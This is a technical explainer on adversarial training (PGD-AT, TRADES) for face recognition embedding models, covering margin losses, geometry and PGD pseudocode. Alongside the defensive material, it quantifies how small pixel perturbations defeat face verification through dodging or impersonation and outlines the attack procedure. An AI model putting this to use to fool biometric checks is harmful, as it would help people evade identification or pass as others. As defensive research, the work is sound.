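# Adversarial training for face recognition: PGD-AT and TRADES on embedding models

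## How face recognition models compare faces, and how small pixel changes defeat them

Face recognition automatically matches people by images of their faces. It is used to unlock phones, approve payments and check travellers at borders. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) divides the field into two tasks: face verification, which is deciding whether two images show the same person, and face identification, which is finding the person in an image among a gallery of enrolled faces. A system can identify a face by verifying it against every entry in the gallery, so findings about pairs of images matter for both tasks.

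Modern systems use deep neural networks to compare faces, and this makes the systems vulnerable to very small changes in an image's pixels. Changes in the right direction can alter the system's answer without a human viewer noticing them. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

### From face crop to match decision

Before a model compares faces, a detector finds the face in each photograph. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that they fall in standard positions. The result is a small aligned crop, often 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a Google model from 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

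The feature extractor, a network usually written f, turns the cropped face image into a list of numbers called an embedding. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used 128 numbers per face, and *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used 512. No single number corresponds to a recognizable feature such as the width of a nose. The direction of the whole vector encodes the identity, and most systems rescale every embedding to length one, which places all faces on the surface of a sphere.

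Two faces are then as different as their embeddings are far apart. The usual measure is the squared distance

D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

where x₁ and x₂ are the two crops. Many papers use cosine similarity instead, the cosine of the angle θ between the embeddings. For vectors of length one the choice makes no difference. Multiplying out the square gives 1 + 1 − 2 f(x₁)·f(x₂), and the last product is the cosine, so

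D = 2 − 2 cos θ.

Identical embeddings have distance 0, embeddings at right angles have distance 2, and opposite ones have distance 4.

The system declares a match if D falls below a verification threshold δ, and otherwise declares two different people. Each model needs its own threshold. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) fitted thresholds to 15 models in *RobFR*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for face recognition, and got values from 1.083 to 1.683. Some of these models would therefore declare a match for a pair at distance 1.3, while others would not.

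Any threshold makes two kinds of mistake, and a pair of rates keeps track of them. The true accept rate (TAR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts:

TAR(δ) = (same-person pairs with D < δ) / (all same-person pairs)

FAR(δ) = (different-person pairs with D < δ) / (all different-person pairs)

Raising δ can raise the TAR and the FAR but cannot lower either. *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, measured this tradeoff on a ready-made model. At the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were about equally common, the TAR was 91.7% and the FAR was 8.3%. Holding the FAR to 1% reduced the TAR to 82.1%. Stronger models do far better. Deng and colleagues report a TAR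 of 97.27% on the IJB-C benchmark with one false accept in 10,000 different-person pairs.

There is no single right way to pick the threshold δ. Yang and colleagues chose the value that gave the best accuracy on a standard test set. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) set a tolerable rate of false matches, then chose the threshold that gave that rate on pairs of people whom they kept out of both training and testing. The second method is closer to what an operator of a real system would want, and the choice affects how hard an attack is.

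### Why the model has never seen the people it compares

Most face recognition models are trained as classifiers on photographs of many thousands of people, each labelled with the person's identity. A classification layer on top of the feature extractor has one learned vector W_j, called a class weight vector, for each identity j. The training loss pulls each embedding towards the vector of its own identity and away from the others. The loss is now usually a margin loss, which requires the embedding to be extra close to the correct vector. Deng and colleagues treat each W_j as the centre of its class.

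These vectors don't help once the model is in use. A traveller at a border gate, for example, was almost certainly not in the training set, so no W_j represents that traveller. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) calls this the open-set setting. In a closed-set setting, every test face belongs to a training identity, so the model can verify a pair of images by classifying each one and checking whether the identities match. Open-set verification has to rely on the distance between the two embeddings instead. Engineers therefore discard the classification layer after training and use the rest of the network to extract the embeddings. *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) describes this standard practice.

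Face recognition models are tested on people who were not in their training data. Schroff and colleagues held out about a million images of such people. Mahmoudifar divided 500 people into 349 for training, 75 for setting the threshold and 76 for the final test, with nobody in more than one group.

Embeddings from a model trained to classify known people may not work on strangers. Classification only requires a face to land on the correct side of a boundary between known people, whereas verification ideally requires the largest distance between two images of one person to be smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people, according to the SphereFace paper. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *SphereFace Revived*, give this mismatch as the reason for comparing embeddings by angle in training as well as in testing, and for adding margins. Models trained this way do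 generalise to strangers. Öztürk and colleagues, who wanted a model to stop recognising particular people, point out that deleting those people's photographs and retraining would not achieve this, because a typical model recognises people it never saw in training.

Open-set use also changes what an attacker can target. An attacker can try to fool an ordinary image classifier by lowering the score of the correct class, but a deployed face recognition model has no class scores. When Yang and colleagues adapted a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, they had to rewrite its formula, which relies on class scores, to use the distance between embeddings instead.

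### What the attacker wants, and what limits the change

The attacker's goal is either dodging or impersonation. In a dodging attack, which Kilany and Mahfouz call "obfuscation", the attacker alters one of two images of the same person so that they no longer match, for instance to escape surveillance. In an impersonation attack, the attacker starts with images of two different people and alters one until the system accepts it as the other person, for instance to get past a face login.

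Both are optimisation problems over the same quantity. Let x be the image that the attacker may alter, x′ the altered version, and r the reference image, which stays fixed. Then the attacker looks for

- dodging: the x′ that maximises D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- impersonation: the x′ that minimises D(x′, r), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A dodging attack succeeds once D reaches the threshold δ, and an impersonation attack succeeds once D drops below it. Either attack can succeed without a visible change to the face or a large change in the embedding, as long as D crosses δ.

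The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. Without it, an attacker could simply paste in a different photograph. Papers measure the size of the change mainly in two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, usually on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for brightness. An l-infinity budget of 2 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 2 levels. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot by changing the others less. Because that sum grows with the number of values in the image (37,632 for a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels), Yang and colleagues divide the l2 norm by the square root of that number, which gives the root-mean-square change per value.

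How well an attacker can solve these problems depends on access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how D responds to a small change in each pixel value. A black-box attacker has neither, and one common method is to build the altered image against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is often available in practice, since companies rarely publish their models' parameters. White-box attacks are still the more demanding test of a defence, because the attacker can use the gradients to search directly for the most damaging pixel changes.

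Öztürk and colleagues observe that face recognition networks are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the distance between two embeddings cannot exceed some constant times the distance between the two images. This bound gives little protection against small pixel changes if the constant is large. An l-infinity budget also lets the attacker change all 37,632 pixel values at once, each in whichever direction moves the embedding as the attacker wants, whereas the effects of random camera noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

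### How little it takes

Yang and colleagues measured this in 2020–21 on undefended models. One of them, ArcFace-IR, is a network with about 44 million parameters trained with the ArcFace margin loss. It correctly classified 99.7% of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of 6,000 image pairs, half of which show the same person. Its threshold was 1.445, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.28, or an angle of 74 degrees.

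For each pair, they searched for the minimum perturbation, the smallest budget at which a given attack succeeds, and reported the median over all pairs. With a white-box attack of 20 small gradient steps, the median l-infinity change was 1.72 out of 255 for dodging and 1.25 out of 255 for impersonation. For half of the different-person pairs, shifting each pixel value by at most 1.25 levels was therefore enough to make the model accept one person as another. A single-step attack needed 2.39 for dodging and 1.55 for impersonation. Under the normalised l2 measure, the 20-step medians were 0.86 for dodging and 0.64 for impersonation. These figures are upper limits on what an attacker needs, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

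For this attack, Yang and colleagues found impersonation easier than dodging against 14 of the 15 undefended models, all but FaceNet, even though they write that impersonation is generally harder. The threshold may be part of the reason. If the embeddings of two strangers are roughly at right angles, their distance is about 2, and an attacker facing ArcFace-IR only has to bring it down to 1.445. Lowering the threshold δ to reduce false accepts would make impersonation harder and dodging easier. But the threshold cannot fully explain the result, because the model with the lowest threshold of the 15, at 1.083, was also easier to impersonate against (0.92) than to dodge (1.41).

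In June 2026, Mahmoudifar got similar results on a different model, a widely used pretrained network. The attack took seven gradient steps, changed each pixel by at most about 1.3 levels out of 255, and used only pairs that the system had judged correctly beforehand. It flipped 49.5% of the same-person decisions and 82.5% of the different-person ones. Even changes of at most about a quarter of a level, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to record, flipped 9.5% of all decisions. Mahmoudifar applied the changes directly to the face crop after detection and alignment, so the figures measure the weakness of the embedding and threshold, not of a complete system with a camera.

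Adversarial training defends against such attacks by including them in training. At each step, the trainer searches for the perturbation within a fixed size limit that harms the current model's performance most, then adjusts the model to withstand it. Researchers developed the two standard forms, PGD-AT and TRADES, for image classifiers, which score every image against a fixed list of classes, but a face recognition model has such a list only during training.

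## The training objective: worst-case loss against class weight vectors

Adversarial training aims for a low loss on the most damaging altered versions of the training images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this goal as one optimisation problem for image classifiers, and PGD-AT for face recognition keeps the same form. The main change is that the loss depends on the class weight vectors, which the engineer discards after training.

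### The min-max problem for classifiers

Let ω stand for a classifier's parameters, and let the loss L(ω, x, y) measure how badly it does on an image x whose correct class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is 0 when p is 1, and about 0.69 when p is one half. Mądry and colleagues' problem is

min over ω of E [ max over η in S of L(ω, x + η, y) ]

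Here η is a perturbation, S is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and E is the average over images and their labels.

The inner maximisation finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, as an attacker would, and the outer minimisation finds parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, training alternates between the two on each batch, updating ω as if the perturbed images were the training data.

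If the worst-case loss for an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can change the answer. This guarantee requires the true maximum loss, but projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual search method, finds a high-loss perturbation that is not provably the worst. The objective averages over images, so it can be low while some images remain easy to attack. Training may also fail to reach a low worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of images correctly under a strong attack.

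### The version for face recognition

Yang and colleagues split the model into the feature extractor and the classification layer, and write the problem for face recognition as

min over ω and W of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ηᵢ in S of L( f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W )

- f is the feature extractor, and ω now stands for its parameters alone.
- W is the matrix whose columns are the class weight vectors W₁, …, W_C, one for each of the C training identities.
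- xᵢ is the i-th of n training images, and yᵢ is the identity of the person in it.
- ηᵢ is the perturbation of that image. Each image gets its own.
- S is the set of perturbations whose l-infinity norm is at most ε. Yang and colleagues set ε to 8 levels out of 255.
- L is a classification loss that compares the embedding f(xᵢ + ηᵢ) with the columns of W.

CASIA-WebFace, the training set that Yang and colleagues used, has 10,575 identities, so W has about 5.4 million weights when the embeddings have 512 dimensions.

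The trainer has to learn W together with f because an identity label is only a number and doesn't specify where on the sphere that identity belongs. Training has to place all photographs of one person close together and keep different people apart, even when they look similar. One could take W from an ordinary model and freeze it, but the extractor would then have to map perturbed faces to positions that suited unperturbed ones. If W can change, training can push apart two identities whose perturbed faces have overlapping embeddings.

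Joint learning can make W_y swing back and forth during training, as Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) work out from the gradient in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*. Each update pulls W_y towards the embeddings of identity y, so if an attack has moved one of those embeddings close to another identity's vector, the update pulls W_y in that direction too. Kilany and Mahfouz also report that training on perturbed faces distorts the embedding space and lowers accuracy on clean images.

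Adversarial training can start from an already trained model. *StyleAT* (2026), a defence against changes in visual style, fine-tunes extractors that have already had ordinary training.

### The margin losses

The formula leaves L open, and Yang and colleagues tried several face recognition losses in it. Write z for the embedding of a face and θ_j for the angle between z and W_j. The plain softmax loss is the cross-entropy with the inner products W_j · z as scores:

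L = −log( e^(W_y · z) / Σ_j e^(W_j · z) )

The inner product of W_j and z equals ‖W_j‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_j, so it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. Since deployed systems compare embeddings by angle alone, CosFace and ArcFace fix every W_j at length one and every embedding at a constant length s, called the scale, so the scores become s cos θ_j. SphereFace, the oldest of the three margin losses, fixes only the length of the weight vectors.

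All three then lower the score of the correct identity. With A for that lowered score, the loss is

L = −log( e^A / (e^A + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s cos θ_j)) )

and the variants differ only in A:

- no margin: A = s cos θ_y
- SphereFace: A = ‖z‖ cos(m θ_y), with ‖z‖ in place of s in the other scores too
- CosFace: A = s (cos θ_y − m)
- ArcFace: A = s cos(θ_y + m)

SphereFace multiplies the angle by the margin m, ArcFace adds m to the angle, and CosFace subtracts m from the cosine. The SphereFace formula holds for angles up to 180/m degrees. Beyond that, cos(m θ) would start to rise again and reward larger angles, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a function that keeps falling. They usually set m to 4. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) use m = 0.35 in *CosFace*, and Deng and colleagues use m = 0.5 radians (28.6 degrees) for ArcFace. Both use s = 64.

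Without a margin, a face is on the right side of the boundary as soon as cos θ_y exceeds every other cosine, whereas with CosFace it has to exceed them by m. Wang and colleagues argue that this gap makes the classifier more robust, since a small perturbation near the boundary is less likely to cause a wrong decision. This is true of perturbations of the embedding, but the argument does not cover how far a given change in the pixels moves the embedding. In Yang and colleagues' tests of undefended models, margin losses alone did not make the models much harder to attack.

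### A worked example with two identities

Suppose there are only two identities, with unit weight vectors at 0 and 60 degrees on a circle, and s = 10. A photograph of the first person has its embedding at 10 degrees, which is 50 degrees from the second vector. A perturbation moves the embedding to 25 degrees, which is 35 degrees from the second vector. A plain classifier still identifies the person correctly because the decision boundary is at 30 degrees.

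With two identities the loss simplifies to log(1 + e^(B − A)), where B = s cos θ₂ is the score of the wrong identity. Without a margin:

- at 10°: A = 10 × 0.985 = 9.85 and B = 10 × 0.643 = 6.43, so L = log(1 + e^(−3.42)) = 0.03
- at 25°: A = 10 × 0.906 = 9.06 and B = 10 × 0.819 = 8.19, so L = log(1 + e^(−0.87)) = 0.35

CosFace with m = 0.35 takes 3.5 off A in both positions:

- at 10°: L = log(1 + e^(−3.42 + 3.5)) = log(1 + e^(0.08)) = 0.73
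- at 25°: L = log(1 + e^(−0.87 + 3.5)) = log(1 + e^(2.63)) = 2.70

ArcFace with m = 0.5 radians adds 28.6 degrees to the angle before taking the cosine:

- at 10°: A = 10 cos 38.6° = 7.81, so L = log(1 + e^(6.43 − 7.81)) = 0.22
- at 25°: A = 10 cos 53.6° = 5.93, so L = log(1 + e^(8.19 − 5.93)) = 2.36

The same 15-degree movement adds about 0.3 to the loss without a margin, 2.0 with CosFace and 2.1 with ArcFace. Training corrects the model more strongly when the loss formula gives the wrong identity a higher probability. For the perturbed face, this probability is 29% without a margin, 93% with CosFace and 91% with ArcFace. So a margin produces a strong correction even for a perturbed face that a plain classifier would still get right.

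The scale s controls how abruptly the loss rises from near zero. The table repeats the calculation with s = 64 and adds SphereFace with m = 4 and an embedding of length 10 or 64.

| Loss | 10°, s = 10 | 25°, s = 10 | 10°, s = 64 | 25°, s = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.03 | 0.35 | below 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.98 | 16.82 |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.0001 | 14.49 |
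| SphereFace, m = 4 | 0.26 | 9.93 | 0.0004 | 63.54 |

At s = 64 with no margin, the perturbed face has almost no loss, even though it has moved three quarters of the way from its starting point to the boundary, so training would barely correct for it. With a margin, the loss is large and grows almost in proportion to how far the face falls short of the margin.

A small scale is no way out when there are many identities. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on s from the number of identities C and the probability P that the model should give to an embedding lying exactly on its own weight vector:

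s ≥ ((C − 1)/C) log( (C − 1) P / (1 − P) )

For the 10,575 identities of CASIA-WebFace and P = 0.9, s must be at least 11.5. At s = 10, even a perfect embedding would give the correct identity a probability of only about 0.68, because the thousands of wrong identities each receive a small share.

It is tempting to think that a margin also leads the attacker in the inner maximisation to a different perturbation. For CosFace it does not. Its loss can be rewritten as

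L = log(1 + e^(sm) R), where R = Σ_{j≠y} e^(s (cos θ_j − cos θ_y))

R does not contain m. Any perturbation that maximizes R also maximizes L, with or without the margin, and the gradients of L and R point in the same direction. The cosine margin therefore changes how much weight training gives to each perturbed face, but not which perturbed face the attack produces for a given model. ArcFace and SphereFace apply the margin to the angle, so it can also change the direction of the search.

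### Why normalised vectors suit adversarial training

Pang and colleagues tested these face recognition techniques on ordinary image classifiers. They call the combination of normalised embeddings, normalised weight vectors and a margin "hypersphere embedding", and give a reason for each part.

Normalising the embedding strengthens the attack used in training. The gradient of an ordinary softmax loss has one component that turns the embedding and another that changes its length. When the classification layer has no bias terms, changing the length never changes which class wins, so it wastes part of the attacker's small budget. Pang and colleagues tested this on an undefended network, where a two-step attack reduced accuracy to 50.4% with the ordinary loss and to 33.8% with the embedding normalised in the loss.

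Normalising the embeddings also helps training. Without normalisation, a network can keep lowering the loss on easy images by making their embeddings longer, and these images then dominate the updates while hard ones have less influence. In adversarial training the hard images are mostly the perturbed ones. With the length fixed, the loss on an easy image can fall only slightly further once its cosine is near 1.

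An untargeted attack usually pushes an image towards a similar class, such as from dog to cat, so some classes attract more attacked images than others. Normalising the weight vectors deals with this imbalance by fixing their length, so training can change only their direction. The margin then spreads the classes further apart.

Pang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, they used FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses gradients. They measured accuracy under attack with 20 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

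| Training method | Clean accuracy, without → with hypersphere embedding | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 86.75% → 86.19% | 53.97% → 59.36% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.62% → 84.88% | 56.48% → 62.02% |
| FreeAT, ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 60.28% → 61.83% | 32.13% → 40.22% |

The gain depends on normalising both the embeddings and the weights. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 54.46% with only the embeddings normalised, 53.93% with only the weights normalised, and 58.95% with both.

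However, much of the gain for PGD-AT disappears under a stronger attack. The attack in the table maximises a cross-entropy that leaves out the scale and the margin. When Pang and colleagues attacked the training loss, which includes both, accuracy fell from 59.36% to 55.25%, only 1.3 points above the model without hypersphere embedding. They used a cosine margin, which cannot change the direction of the gradient, so the scale must account for the difference. At a scale of 1 the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes, while at their training scale of 15 it pushes mainly towards the nearest one. The ImageNet figures come from the weaker attack, so they may overstate the benefit too.

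These results are for image classification rather than face recognition. The test images belong to classes that the models saw in training, and accuracy means naming the right class. The best settings are unlikely to carry over to faces. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, s = 15 and m = 0.2 gave the highest accuracy under attack, and raising m to 0.5 cut it from 62.02% to 56.27% and clean accuracy from 84.88% to 74.71%. Face models use a scale of 64, partly because they have far more classes. For P = 0.9, Wang and colleagues' bound requires a scale of about 4 with ten classes and 11.5 for CASIA-WebFace. The reasoning about wasted attack steps and neglected hard examples does carry over, since it doesn't depend on what the images show.

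### Training defends one comparison, deployment makes another

Min-max training protects the comparison between a perturbed embedding and the class weight vectors, but an attacker on a deployed system chooses the perturbation to change how the embedding compares with that of another photograph.

A model that is robust in training may not be robust in deployment. In the earlier example, the two identities' weight vectors are at 0 and 60 degrees, and the attacked photograph of the first person is at 25 degrees. If another photograph of the first person is at −20 degrees and a photograph of the second person is at 40 degrees, a plain classifier gets all three right, because each is closer to its own weight vector than to the other. But the attacked photograph is 45 degrees from the first person's other photograph and only 15 degrees from the second person's, so no verification threshold can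 accept the same-person pair and reject the different-person pair.

What would be enough? Suppose that no allowed perturbation can take an embedding more than α degrees from its own weight vector, that unperturbed reference images lie within β degrees of theirs, and that the weight vectors of different identities are at least φ degrees apart. Let τ be the verification threshold as an angle. Angles on a sphere obey the triangle inequality, so the attacked image is at most α + β from any reference image of the same person, and at least φ − α − β from any reference image of someone else. Both dodging and impersonation must fail if

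α + β < τ < φ − α − β

Such a threshold exists only if α + β < φ/2, whereas correct classification under attack needs only α < φ/2. Verification therefore needs clusters that are tighter by β, the natural spread of a person's photographs.

Margins tend to have this effect. In a hypothetical example, six identities are spaced 60 degrees apart around a circle, and training makes every perturbed face satisfy the margin.

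- With CosFace at m = 0.35, each face lies within 9.5 degrees of its weight vector. Two faces of one person are at most 19 degrees apart, and faces of different people at least 41.
- With SphereFace at m = 4, the limits are 24 and 36 degrees.
- With ArcFace at m = 0.5, they are 31.4 and 28.6 degrees, so the ranges overlap slightly. An additive angular margin has to exceed half the angle between neighbouring vectors to separate them.

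Liu and colleagues did this calculation for SphereFace on clean faces and found that m must be at least 3 when the class weight vectors are evenly spaced in a plane. The same geometry holds for perturbed faces if they also satisfy the margin.

A circle makes the objective look better than it is, though, because every direction away from a weight vector leads towards a neighbour. In more dimensions, an embedding can move away from its own vector without approaching another. In the two-identity example, if an embedding of the first person tilts out of the plane of the two weight vectors by an angle a, its cosine is cos a with its own vector and ½ cos a with the other. The CosFace condition, cos a − ½ cos a ≥ 0.35, holds for tilts of up to 45.6 degrees. Two photographs of one person that tilt in opposite directions can then be 91 degrees apart and still satisfy the margin. A system using the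 74-degree threshold that Yang and colleagues fitted to ArcFace-IR would classify them as different people.

More identities leave less room for this, but don't remove it. If thousands of weight vectors are spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, every movement of the embedding changes some of the scores, but each only slightly. The movement is about 22.6 (√512) times as large as the typical change in a cosine. A typical change of 0.02 therefore corresponds to a movement of 0.45, which turns the embedding by 26 degrees. The training loss may hardly change, because it depends mainly on the scores of the correct identity and its closest competitors.

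It also matters whether W_y is near the centre of its identity's embeddings. Deng and colleagues measured the angle between each weight vector and that centre in ordinarily trained models. The average was 14.3 degrees with ArcFace and 44.3 degrees with normalised vectors and no margin. In the second model, keeping a face close to W_y would mean keeping it close to a point far from the embeddings of the person's other photographs. This is a good reason to use a margin loss in adversarial training, although the measurement would have to be repeated on adversarially trained models to confirm it.

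People outside the training set have no weight vector, so the condition for them must depend on the extractor alone. If no allowed perturbation can turn a face's embedding by more than ρ degrees, none can change the decision for a pair whose angle differs from the threshold by more than ρ. Deng and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of this margin. On LFW, ArcFace embeddings lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of their identity. If two photographs of one person deviate from the centre in unrelated directions, their embeddings are about 39 degrees apart, which is 35 degrees below a threshold of 74. If two strangers' embeddings are at right angles, they are only 16 degrees above it. The figures come from two different models, but they suggest that impersonation needs a smaller turn than dodging, which fits the finding that impersonation was easier against most undefended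 models.

The min-max problem does not bound ρ for faces of people outside the training set. For those faces, ρ can only become small indirectly, if the extractor learns to ignore pixel patterns that would have moved the embeddings of the training faces and then ignores them in other faces too. This seems to happen to a large extent. Yang and colleagues attacked the distance between pairs of embeddings, not the scores against W. The median l-infinity perturbation that a 20-step attack needed was about 10 levels or more out of 255 for adversarially trained models, and less than 2 for undefended ones. To avoid relying on this indirect effect, a trainer can use pairs or triplets of images in the loss in place of W.

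## Finding the worst-case perturbation with projected gradient descent

The inner maximisation can't be solved with a formula because the loss depends on the pixels through a deep network, so the trainer has to search for the solution. At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trims any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. The word "descent" comes from minimisation problems, but here the method uses gradient ascent.

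If x_t is the image after t steps, the next image is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α sign(∇L) ), with L = L( f(x_t), y, W )

- ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.
- sign replaces each entry with +1 or −1, or with 0 if the entry is exactly zero.
- α is now the step size, not an angle.
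- Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.

Yang and colleagues use this update to train face recognition models on CASIA-WebFace. Their l-infinity budget is 8 levels out of 255, and the attack takes 9 steps of 1 level each. The attack raises the same loss that training lowers. With these settings, one pass through the training loop looks like this:

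```
for each batch of face crops x with identities y:

    x_adv = x                        # or x plus random noise within the budget

    repeat 9 times:
        z     = f(x_adv)             # forward pass: one embedding per face
        loss  = L(z, y, W)           # score z against every class weight vector
        g     = d loss / d x_adv     # gradient for every pixel value
        x_adv = x_adv + 1 * sign(g)  # sign step of 1 level
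        x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - 8, x + 8)    # projection onto the budget
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 255)          # valid pixel values only

    loss = L(f(x_adv), y, W)
    change f and W to lower loss     # the only update of the model
```

During the nine steps, f and W stay fixed and only the images change. The trainer then updates f and W on the perturbed faces and discards those faces. The model will have changed by the time the same photographs come up again, so the search has to start over.

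### Why the step uses only the sign

Over a distance as short as one level, the loss is nearly linear in the pixel values, so its change is approximately the sum of each value's gradient entry times its movement. An l-infinity budget limits each value separately, so the sum is largest when every value moves the full step in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small the gradient. Pang and colleagues prove this for the linear approximation and show that the loss rises by α times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

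For an image with only three pixel values and gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01 per level, a sign step of 1 level raises the loss by 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.71. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that its largest movement is also 1 level, moves the values by 1, −0.4 and 0.02 and raises the loss by 0.58. A face crop has 37,632 values, so even tiny contributions can add up to a large one. Under an l2 budget, the best direction is instead the raw gradient, rescaled to the step length.

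PGD recomputes the gradient at every step because it changes as the image changes. *AdvBiom*, a 2023 work on attacks against biometric systems, describes PGD as stronger than the single-step attack on an ArcFace model, though more visible. In one of its examples, a face altered with PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the original, below the 0.36 the model needed for a match at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

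### The gradient of a cosine score

Backpropagation first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, which depends on the cosine scores. It then propagates that gradient back through the network to the pixels, as in any deep network.

Let z be the embedding before normalisation, ẑ = z/‖z‖ its direction, and W_j a class weight vector of length one. Then

cos θ_j = (W_j · z) / ‖z‖

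The derivative of W_j · z with respect to z is W_j, and the derivative of ‖z‖ is ẑ. The quotient rule gives

∇_z cos θ_j = W_j / ‖z‖ − (W_j · z) ẑ / ‖z‖² = (W_j − cos θ_j ẑ) / ‖z‖

The subtraction removes the part of W_j that points along the embedding z, leaving a vector perpendicular to z. Moving z along this vector turns it towards W_j. The gradient has length sin θ_j / ‖z‖, which is zero when z points in the same direction as W_j and largest when they are at 90 degrees.

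The loss combines these gradients. With no margin or a CosFace margin,

∇_z L = s Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇_z cos θ_j − ∇_z cos θ_y)

where p_j is the probability that the loss formula gives to identity j. Each wrong identity contributes a pull towards its own weight vector and a push away from the correct one, both in proportion to its probability. Pang and colleagues derive the same weighting for ordinary classifiers.

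ArcFace adds its margin to the angle, which multiplies the term ∇_z cos θ_y by sin(θ_y + m) / sin θ_y. For m = 0.5 radians, this factor is 3.6 at an angle of 10 degrees and 1.9 at 25 degrees. An ArcFace attack is therefore directed more at moving away from the correct weight vector, and less at approaching a wrong one, than a CosFace attack from the same embedding.

### How a large scale flattens the loss

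The probabilities p_j shrink very quickly as the scale s grows. In the earlier example with weight vectors at 0 and 60 degrees and no margin, the wrong identity has a probability of 3% at s = 10 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at s = 64 for a face at 10 degrees. The slope of the loss falls from 0.30 per radian to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so turning the embedding a little barely changes the loss.

Tiny gradients can stall PGD because computers round. In exact arithmetic their size wouldn't matter, since PGD uses only the sign of each entry. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a correct-identity probability of 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to exactly 1. Code that computes the correct identity's part of the gradient as p_y − 1 then gets zero, and the push away from W_y disappears. In 16-bit arithmetic the wrong identity's probability can also round to zero. The whole gradient is then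 zero and the image doesn't move, unless the trainer first multiplies the loss by a large constant.

A margin sometimes helps. In this example, CosFace with m = 0.35 raises the wrong identity's probability to 62% and the slope to 38 per radian. But if a face is 10 degrees from its own vector and the other 10,574 identities of CASIA-WebFace are all at right angles to the face, their probabilities add up to only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, even with the margin. Rounding then removes the push away from W_y, which is the main part of the true gradient because the pulls towards thousands of unrelated vectors mostly cancel out. As a result, the first steps of the search may go in a nearly useless direction.

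One remedy is to use a smaller scale in the attack than in training, but to keep it large enough that the attack still targets the closest competitor.

### Nine steps in a budget of eight

Suppose one pixel value is 120 and its gradient stays positive throughout. The budget allows values from 112 to 128. Starting from the original image, each step adds 1, so the value reaches the edge of the budget, 128, after the eighth step. The ninth step takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

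If the gradient for a pixel value changes sign between steps, some of the steps cancel out. For example, five one-level steps up and four down move a value from 120 to 121. A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the maximum the image format allows. *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (Zhong and Deng, 2019) enforces both the perturbation budget and the pixel range in one operation. It also uses steps of 1 level, and its rule for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of 8.

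With a random start, the same nine steps may not reach the edge of the budget. A value that starts at the lower edge, 112, can only climb to 121. If starting values are spread evenly over the budget, only the 56% that start at 119 or higher can reach the upper edge by climbing steadily for nine steps. Pang and colleagues use ten steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10. These cover 20 levels, more than the 16 between the two edges, so their search can reach either edge from any start. Adding a random start to the face settings probably calls for longer steps or more of them.

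### Choices inside the attack

**Start point.** Song, He and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training*, start PGD at a random point within the budget, as is common for image classifiers. Zhong and Deng start at the unperturbed image, and they trained face recognition models this way. For attacks with many steps the choice seems to matter little. Yang and colleagues tested their face models only with the fixed-start version because they consider the two about equally strong. That is a judgement about test attacks, so its extension to training is an inference. (TRADES does need a random start, since the gradient of its penalty is zero at the unperturbed image.)

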